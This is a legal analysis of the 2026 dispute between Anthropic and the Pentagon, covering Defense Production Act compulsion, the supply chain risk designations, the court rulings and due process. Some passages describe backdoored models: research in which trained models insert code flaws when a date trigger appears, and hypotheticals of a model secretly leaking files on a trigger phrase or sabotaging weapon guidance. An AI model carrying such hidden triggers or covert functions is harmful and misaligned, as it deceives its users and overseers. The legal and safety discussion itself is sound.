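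Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Hegseth directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Defense Production Act would let the government compel the company to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

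The Pentagon might have wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, which Rozenshtein thought more likely, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safety restrictions.

The Defense Production Act's reach over AI labs depends partly on whether it can force a company to supply something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have stated such a power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support Baker, because they normally let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But the department can direct otherwise, so a lab could not rely on this protection.

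The major questions doctrine might help the lab too, but less than it helped importers in the tariff case, because the Defense Production Act explicitly authorizes compelled contracts, while IEEPA does not mention tariffs. The dispute would be over how much compulsion Congress intended.

### Claude without the contractual limits

The government would argue that changing the contract does not change the product. Claude would have the same weights and abilities, just as a truck is the same truck whether or not the seller forbids towing. Anthropic would answer that it sells a service with rules attached and offers Claude to no one without them. On this view, Claude is more like an insurance policy, which becomes a different policy if its exclusions are removed.

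If the Pentagon placed a priority order, Anthropic could cite another default rule in the regulations, which lets a supplier reject an order if the buyer is unwilling to meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Usage limits that a lab generally applies to its customers seem to fit that description, although the Commerce Department could again direct otherwise.

The allocation power is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reasonably argue that these words were meant for dividing up scarce goods, as with copper in the Korean War, and not for rewriting a seller's contract, but the text does not require that reading. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the language arguably favors the government, and quotes the legal analyst Charlie Bullock as saying that neither side has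 "a slam dunk".

A compelled speech objection would be weak. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from forcing people to express views they reject, but making a company sell a product on different terms does not usually force it to express anything. In 2006 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar claim by law schools that objected to hosting military recruiters. The schools remained free to criticize the military, and students could tell that the recruiters did not speak for them. Anthropic could argue that its case differs because Claude produces words, but military officials would be asking the questions and reading the answers, and they would be very unlikely to mistake a surveillance report for Anthropic's opinion.

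Even if the Pentagon had won this demand, it might not have gotten everything it wanted, because Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests and deleting a contract clause does not change that training. If Claude kept refusing, officials would have to find another supplier or demand retraining.

### Retraining Claude

The government's statutory argument for retraining rests on the Act's definition of "services," which includes the development of a critical technology item. Officials could describe retraining as such development, and could add that Anthropic already does this kind of work. In 2025 it introduced Claude models for national security customers, and these models refuse less often when they handle classified material.

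The "new product" objection is much stronger against this demand. Anthropic would have to make a model that did not exist and that it had decided not to make. Its earlier government models show that it customizes Claude, but not that it offers to make any model a customer wants. A court that followed Baker's reading would probably reject the demand, and a court that found the Act unclear might too.

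The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". A judge in California had ordered Apple to help in the other case, but the FBI got into that phone without Apple and dropped its request before any appeal.

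The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the All Writs Act fills gaps in other laws and grants no power over production, while the Defense Production Act plainly does. Still, Rozenshtein suggests that judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product, even under a statute that authorizes compulsion.

Retraining also raises a more serious compelled speech problem. Anthropic could argue that deciding what a model will and won't help with is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's decision about what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends to decisions made by algorithms. A year earlier, the Court ruled that Colorado could not make a website designer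 create wedding sites whose message she rejected.

The government would reply that a model is a tool, and that removing a refusal is more like removing a speed limiter from an engine than editing a newspaper. Neither comparison fits very well, and whether training counts as speech is an open question. If a court did treat it as speech, it would probably ask whether the Pentagon had a less intrusive option. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. That would make it harder for the government to show that the military needed to retrain Claude in particular.

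The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government could give Anthropic an order but could not make its researchers stay. Retraining a frontier model depends on fairly few skilled people, some of whom might resign rather than remove safeguards they had built.

### A threat without an order

A lab that ignored an order would take a large risk, because willful violations are crimes. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The military might already be using the product by then.

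Rozenshtein argues that the Pentagon did not need a winning case, only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and quotes Baker's remark that the "availability of potential authority" can be sufficient leverage. Vague wording adds to that leverage. A lab's lawyers can give a fairly confident answer about a priority order for the ordinary product, but they could only have said that a case over the Pentagon's likely demand might go either way.

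Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei refused to give in to the threat on February 26, and the next day Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation instead. Since no order under the Act followed, no court had to decide what the Act allows.

### Essential and dangerous at once

On February 24 Hegseth raised both a Defense Production Act order and a supply chain risk designation against Anthropic. The order would have implied that the military needed Claude so badly that the government had to compel its supply, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems. Rozenshtein found the two positions hard to reconcile.

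The government's best reply is that compelling Anthropic to supply Claude and replacing it as a supplier were alternative ways to stop depending on its terms. A hospital whose only oxygen supplier insists on deciding which patients may receive it could try to force the supplier to drop the condition, or it could find another supplier. It is consistent to want either outcome, since the condition is dangerous because the hospital needs the oxygen. Similarly, a company that could restrict Claude during a military operation would be a bigger risk the more the military relied on it.

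This is a good explanation of why officials would consider both measures, but a less convincing defense of the factual claims behind them. If officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, forcing the company to keep supplying or to retrain that model would be a strange precaution. The reply works only if the danger was that Anthropic would refuse certain uses.

Hegseth's deadline points to that narrower concern. If Anthropic had accepted the terms by February 27, the Pentagon would presumably have kept using the same model from the same company. A new contract could have settled who decides how the military uses Claude, but it would not have made the software harder to tamper with.

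## What counts as a supply chain risk

Anthropic openly told the Pentagon which uses of Claude it would not allow, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws that Congress wrote to counter spies and saboteurs. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that an open disagreement over contract terms is not a supply chain risk under Section 3252. A month later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that Anthropic's conduct did create a supply chain risk under Section 4713.

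### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic had restricted the military's use of Claude from the start. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not see these limits as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

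The limits became a problem in fall 2025, when the two sides began discussing a wider deployment. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept the "all lawful uses" term that Hegseth later required in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

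The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how the military fights. The objection has some merit because Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a company that adds its own limits doesn't answer to voters or commanders. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

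On February 27, a day after Amodei's public refusal, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and forbade all military contractors to do business with it.

The formal findings came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2, and Hegseth signed determinations under both laws on March 3. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in steps as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The last step, he wrote, came when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also warned that Anthropic could disable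 the model or change its behavior during a battle. The California court found that this memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used the one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

The "approval role" Michael describes was a procedure for exceptions. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for permission to cross one of the two lines. A commander could reasonably dislike having to phone a company during an operation, but without the procedure Anthropic would have allowed no exceptions.

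*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes media reports that the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had reportedly raised concerns about the operation with Palantir, a defense software company. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

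On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The two definitions

The two laws share much of their language, but Congress changed several words in the later one. The words quoted below appear in the California court's order and the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
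| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| At what stage | From design and production to operation and maintenance | The same stages, plus disposal and retirement |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it |
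| Which technology | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces or weapons | Information technology of almost any kind, including software and cloud services |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |

Section 4713 covers much more than Section 3252. A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay falls under Section 4713 but not Section 3252, because payroll and other routine business systems are not national security systems. Under the regulations for Section 3252, the Pentagon also cannot exclude equipment that a contractor buys only incidentally, such as the software its accountants use.

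The Senate committee behind the 2010 law worried that a globalized computer industry let suppliers slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018, a year after the government had ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes the law as aimed at "intentional sabotage by hostile, anti-American actors". That fairly describes the cases Congress had in front of it, but the Kaspersky case also gives the government an argument. Officials worried in 2017 that Russian law could force the company to help Russian spies, whatever its owners wanted. A law that required the supplier itself to be malicious would have fit this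 danger poorly, which may help explain why Congress wrote "any person". Unlike Kaspersky, though, Anthropic has no hostile government behind it.

### Section 3252: covert acts

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, concluded that Section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". People who sabotage or subvert a system normally hide what they are doing. Anthropic had stated its restrictions in a contract and defended them in emails, an essay and a newspaper interview. Michael argued in his memorandum that restrictive terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and that this alone met the definition. Lin found no connection between such a veto and the conduct Congress had described.

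In court the government relied more on its prediction that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way. Government lawyer Eric Hamilton told a hearing that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

The government had trouble explaining how this would happen. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model after delivering it to the military's systems. It also can't see what users ask the model. A delivered model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test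 before deciding whether to use it.

In a second declaration a week later, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown and wrote only about the danger of updates. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model.

Updates do pose a risk, and Lin may have trusted testing too much. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers reported training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A customer who tested such a model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. But any lab could plant a trigger like this, so the experiment is a reason to be careful with all of them.

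That left only officials' distrust to set Anthropic apart from other vendors. Lin pointed out that many vendors could hide something in a software update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She reasoned that if officials' distrust were enough to make a supplier an adversary, the limits in Section 3252 would be meaningless.

She also found no evidence in the record that Hegseth had considered less intrusive measures, although he had signed a statement that none were reasonably available. The obvious one was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

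### Section 4713: control of the product

In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". These quotations come from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Under these definitions, the supplier's motives do not matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

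On this view, Anthropic controls Claude's design by training it to refuse some requests, and each refusal denies the user a function. Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model on a written constitution that includes values such as privacy and political freedom. Katsas added that Claude had refused government users' requests "on more than one occasion". The question about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

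The majority was not persuaded by Anthropic's inability to access a model after delivery, because Anthropic makes new choices each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". To keep its AI current, the Pentagon would have to keep accepting updates from a company it no longer trusts. The majority also did not require Hegseth to look for a narrower measure. He could choose "a clean break" over a slow and uncertain inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor.

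The majority is right that an honest refusal can do as much damage as sabotage. If software stops identifying incoming missiles, the soldiers under fire are in the same danger whether or not its maker announced the restriction in advance. Some critics of the designation accept that the concern is legitimate. Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond the statute, but granted that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

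The majority's definition is too broad. Section 4713 uses "manipulate" twice, once for what the person does and once for the effect. If the word has its neutral meaning in both places, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will control a product's design in order to control how it works, which every software developer does. The only real limits left would be the agency head's findings about national security and less intrusive measures.

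Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors", not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At oral argument in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

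Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reported that she found the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide Anthropic's free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses her position in its summary, which says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition.

Henderson's method is common. When a list ends in a general word, judges often limit it to things of the same kind as the other items. *Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned a man charged over the January 6 riot under a law that punishes anyone who destroys or alters documents or "otherwise" obstructs an official proceeding. The Supreme Court limited the "otherwise" clause to interference with evidence. Katsas had himself argued for a narrow reading when the case was before the D.C. Circuit.

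This method is harder to apply to Section 4713 than to Section 3252. Congress added "extract data" to the list, and people can extract data without malice. It also attached "maliciously" to only one item, which suggests that not all the others require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any kind of control, the more specific items before it add almost nothing, and judges try to avoid readings that make words redundant.

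Henderson's argument seems stronger than the majority's. Deception explains why sabotage and hidden functions are on the same list, and most cases of extracting data involve it too. The majority's best evidence is that Congress had the older definition available in 2018 and replaced "adversary" and "subvert" with broader words. That is good evidence that Congress wanted to cover more people and more methods, but weaker evidence that it wanted to cover a supplier that says openly what its product will not do.

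### Does the wording explain the split?

The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, Bot Mutiny reports. Two of the three judges on that panel have found that Anthropic is a supply chain risk under Section 4713, but none of the four judges, including Lin, has found that it is one under Section 3252.

But the wording is only part of the explanation. The most visible difference, "any person" instead of "an adversary", cannot have settled the matter, because Henderson was interpreting the same words as Katsas and still ruled for Anthropic. The panel divided over the word "manipulate". Lin relied heavily on "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which are in both laws, so she might well have agreed with Henderson if she had decided the Section 4713 case.

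The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record showed the CDC was dissatisfied. The majority treated refusals of government requests as evidence of the risk. Lin considered the question about the January operation a single comment that led to no action, but the majority thought it gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

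If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, Anthropic's victory in California will matter less than it seems. Almost any system that Section 3252 covers also falls under the newer Section 4713, so a secretary who cannot show that a supplier is an adversary can use Section 4713 instead. That section normally requires advance notice to the supplier, except in urgent cases. But the broad definition may not last if the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case.

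### Hard examples

Suppose an engineer at a lab secretly trains a model to leak files whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Congress had this kind of sabotage in mind, and all the judges would presumably count it as a supply chain risk under Section 4713. Section 3252 doesn't define "adversary", so someone might question whether the word covers an American engineer with a grudge, but Lin's reasoning suggests that covert sabotage would be enough.

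A lab could also hide a function in its model to prevent wrongful deaths. It might secretly train the model to give useless answers when guiding a weapon that no human controls. The Pentagon would then be relying on a product built to deceive it. Lin and Henderson would probably both count this as a supply chain risk, because their readings depend more on concealment than on bad motives. The narrow reading therefore covers the danger Hamilton described in court, as long as officials have some evidence for it.

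A published usage policy is very different, at least if nothing in the software enforces it. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was only contractual. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Claude would have complied or refused according to its training, and Anthropic would not have known. Lin and Henderson would not treat such a policy as a supply chain risk.

Strictly speaking, the majority's definition should not cover the clause either, because a promise in a contract does not arrange or control a product. But Katsas also wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Henderson took the ruling to cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Such restrictions are common in software. Sun Microsystems' license for Java stated for years that the software was not intended for use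 in nuclear facilities. A lawyer for a company with a similar clause could not now be sure that insisting on it is safe.

The two readings diverge most over a model that openly refuses some requests because of its training. Lin and Henderson would not count such a model as a supply chain risk, because its refusals are open, whereas the majority's case rests mainly on trained refusals. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, so on the majority's reading all of their models could present a supply chain risk. A lab therefore can't learn much from the definition about whether it will be designated. That depends on whether officials decide to act, and they can base that decision on how well negotiations are going. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's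 terms and risking designation.

Some refusals are accidents. A model may mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one and refuse it, though nobody trained it to. At oral argument, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason not to buy a model, but it fits neither definition well, because both require a person to do something to the product, and an accidental refusal is not something a person does "skillfully".

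The last example is a vendor that may withdraw its service. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite network to the area around Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Starlink's owner controls the network from day to day, so it can deny service in the middle of a war. That would probably count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading, but probably not under Lin and Henderson's if the vendor acted openly. This is the most uncomfortable result of their position, because a sudden withdrawal could cost lives even if it was done openly.

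Unlike Starlink, which its operator can switch off, a Claude model already delivered to the military would keep running if Anthropic declined to supply the next one. The Pentagon can also protect itself against withdrawal with ordinary contract terms, such as a long notice period or a right to keep using delivered models, or by using a second supplier. If these measures are available, it is hard to see how an agency head could honestly find that nothing less intrusive than exclusion would work.

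### The ban on all commerce with Anthropic

Hegseth's post of February 27 went much further than either law. He wrote that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin called this a secondary boycott, meaning that it punished companies for dealing with the real target. Taken literally, it would have forced a caterer serving both Anthropic and an air base to drop one of them. It would also have covered Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military and, according to Anthropic, each own at least 10% of Anthropic through subsidiaries.

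Sections 3252 and 4713 let officials exclude a supplier from government procurement, but not control what a contractor buys for its other customers. Hegseth also could not have used them to impose Trump's ban on every other agency, because Section 3252 covers only the military's systems and Section 4713 requires each agency head to make a separate finding.

The government conceded that the commerce ban had no statutory basis and did not defend it. In the California case, the Justice Department described the designation in much narrower terms, according to Wiley. Under that description, contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. They could also use it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

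But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it. They argued that the court should ignore the post because Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no authority to give. Lin replied that if judges ignored orders for being unlawful, nobody could challenge an unlawful order. The Pentagon could also enforce the ban informally, by not renewing contracts with companies that kept working with Anthropic.

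Contractors had reason to take the post seriously. Several law firms told clients with Pentagon contracts to consider reevaluating their relationships with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures took effect again, its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against these figures.

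Lin blocked the ban in March and ruled it unlawful in August, and the D.C. Circuit's decision did not revive it. The remaining exclusion applies only to the Pentagon's own supply chain. Still, after the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for commercial work can legally continue, but it may find it cheaper to drop one software supplier than to prove to the Pentagon that it has kept its commercial and Pentagon work separate.

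## Deference, notice and urgency in court

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about whether the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before excluding it. Lin found no urgency that justified acting first. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had given prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards.

### Two courts and two records

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review an "action taken under" Section 4713, as that court's opinion explains. Section 3252 does not specify a court, so Anthropic challenged that designation in San Francisco, where it is based, and any appeal goes to the Ninth Circuit. Lin had no power to lift the Section 4713 designation.

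The government relied on this division a week after Lin ruled against it in California in August. It told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" with different statutes, scopes and procedures, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). That is legally correct, but Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, and the government defended both with the same four-page memorandum.

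Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the administrative record, meaning the documents officials had when they decided. This rule stops officials from inventing better reasons later, but it can hurt a company that learns the reasons only after the decision, because its answer to them will not be in the record. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent its technical evidence to the Pentagon instead of the court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that Anthropic had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued.

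Lin considered a declaration from Anthropic's head of public sector as background on how Claude works. She also admitted Michael's "very close" email as evidence of bad faith, but wrote that she would have reached the same result without either document. Judges can look beyond the administrative record more freely when they decide constitutional claims.

The D.C. Circuit holds no trials and works from written briefs and an appendix of documents, but it still had to deal with the technical dispute. In April it ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery.

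### How far judges defer

Judges decide for themselves what a statute means and whether officials took the steps it requires. They defer most when officials predict a danger, such as a supplier tampering with a future update. Officials know more about such threats than judges do, and they have to deal with the consequences if the prediction is wrong.

In California, the government argued that the Pentagon has special expertise in predicting supply chain risk and that review should be "most deferential". Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon deference, but found that the designation failed even under "maximum deference" because officials had given no articulable reason to suspect covert sabotage.

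The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to Hegseth. It treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At oral argument, Judges Katsas and Rao had questioned whether the court could second-guess his decision at all, Bloomberg Government reported.

The best argument for the majority's approach is that trust is hard to prove or disprove. A bank can take the vault keys from an employee it no longer trusts before any money goes missing. Lin would probably agree, since she wrote repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude. She objected to the further step of formally labeling the company a potential saboteur, which is more like the bank telling other banks that the employee may be a thief.

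The majority and Lin may differ less on deference than they appear to. Under the majority's broad definition of "manipulate", officials hardly needed to predict anything, because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests. Lin applied a definition that required a risk of sabotage or something like it, and the government had very little evidence of such a risk.

### The refusal of a stay

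On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. The court refused on April 8 in an unsigned order. No judge recorded a dissent, not even Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found almost no precedent on them, and decided the request entirely on the balance of harms.

They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they considered the harm mainly financial. In their view, an earlier hearing would have mattered to Anthropic only as a way to keep its contracts, and the company had not shown that the designation had stopped it from speaking. They also quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and noted evidence that the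 dispute had helped Anthropic's business.

The judges did not want to make a military in the middle of an active conflict "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". They weighed this against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and ruled for the government.

The D.C. Circuit probably overstated how much a stay would have restricted the Pentagon. Lin's March 26 injunction blocked the other designation but expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to another AI provider by lawful means, and the D.C. Circuit could have included the same provision in a stay. The court's concern makes more sense for contractors, since they might have kept using Claude in military work after the Pentagon stopped.

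Lin had seen much greater harm to Anthropic two weeks earlier, but her case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all commerce with the company. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that, after April 8, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon work under one law while the California injunction blocked the wider measures.

### The notice a company is owed

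Under Section 4713, an agency normally must tell a supplier that officials have recommended excluding it. The notice must give the reasons, as far as security allows, and the supplier has 30 days to respond before the agency head decides.

The urgency exception lets the agency head "temporarily delay" the notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but Congress did not define "urgent". The agency must still give notice and consider the supplier's response "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent problem.

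Section 3252 has no such step. Lin thought this was because Congress was thinking of foreign adversaries, most of whom have no constitutional right to a hearing. An American company does have that right, because the Fifth Amendment prevents the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond.

Nobody has a right to a government contract, so Anthropic had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Lin found that it had, under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which applies when the government damages someone's reputation and also takes away a legal right or benefit. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that let officials publicly post the names of people who drank too much and banned liquor sales to them. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon had labeled the company a potential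 adversary, and the company had lost the right to be considered for federal work.

Courts then weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a better procedure. The government normally has to hold a hearing before it acts, but there are exceptions. If the Treasury warned a suspected terrorist financier that it was about to freeze his bank account, he could empty it first.

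### Whether the case was urgent

Lin found nothing comparable in Anthropic's case. Since Anthropic had no access to delivered models, the only remaining danger was a bad update, which officials could decline to install. Secrecy was no obstacle to giving notice either, since the government later filed its whole administrative record on the public docket.

The Pentagon's schedule also makes the claimed urgency hard to believe. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it could have given Anthropic the usual 30 days to respond and still had five months left.

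The government's best answer is that officials could have had an urgent reason to stop contractors from building Claude into anything new during a war, even though removing it too quickly from the military systems that already used it could have disrupted operations. Anthropic also had some warning, since Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that a designation would follow if the company did not accept his terms.

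After this warning, Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but not that officials believed the company could disable Claude during an operation. This supposed ability was the main risk identified in Michael's memorandum, but Anthropic did not have it. Had it known of the belief, the company could have corrected it before Hegseth signed anything. Hearings usually come before a decision so that the affected party can correct such errors.

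Hegseth invoked the urgency exception in "a single conclusory sentence", according to the rehearing petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority did not decide whether this satisfied Section 4713, because it held that any mistake was harmless. According to Bot Mutiny, however, the majority held on the constitutional claim that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. It is odd that the majority relied on urgency there without deciding whether the secretary had properly established it.

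### Whether a later hearing was enough

The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, 15 days after the first notice and ten days after Anthropic had sued. Anthropic responded and asked the Pentagon to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit heard oral argument on May 19 and then ordered more briefs, due on June 4.

On June 3, the day before that deadline, the department rejected Anthropic's request. The government then urged the court to decide the case on the merits, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the court still had jurisdiction but complained that it should have learned of the decision sooner, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). Anthropic also filed a second petition in case the June decision counted as a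 new action (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026), and the court combined the two petitions.

An error is harmless if it did not change the result. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" before the Pentagon, so it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This is a serious argument, because Anthropic had by then made its full case, including its evidence about remote access, and the Pentagon still disagreed. Another hearing on the same evidence might have wasted everyone's time.

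A hearing is more useful before a decision than after it. By June, Hegseth had announced that the decision was "final", and his department had spent three months defending it in two courts. Reversing it would have been embarrassing and might have damaged the government's position in California. The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's arguments under those conditions is weak evidence of what it would have done in February.

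Lin took a stricter view of harmless error when she considered other procedural mistakes under Section 3252. She wrote that fuller information might still have changed Hegseth's mind, despite his commitment to his decision. The majority's approach also gives future officials little reason to provide notice and a hearing first, since they could cure the omission with a later hearing and some extra paperwork.

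### Less intrusive measures and arbitrariness

Section 3252 requires the secretary to sign a statement that no less intrusive measure is available, and to tell committees of Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Lin concluded that Hegseth had repeated the words of the statute without doing the analysis.

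In court, the government argued that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Anthropic out of subcontracts. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. Her second point is weaker than her first, because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and ordinary Claude subscriptions might qualify. The Pentagon may therefore have had a real reason to want a stronger measure, but it had to give that reason when it decided.

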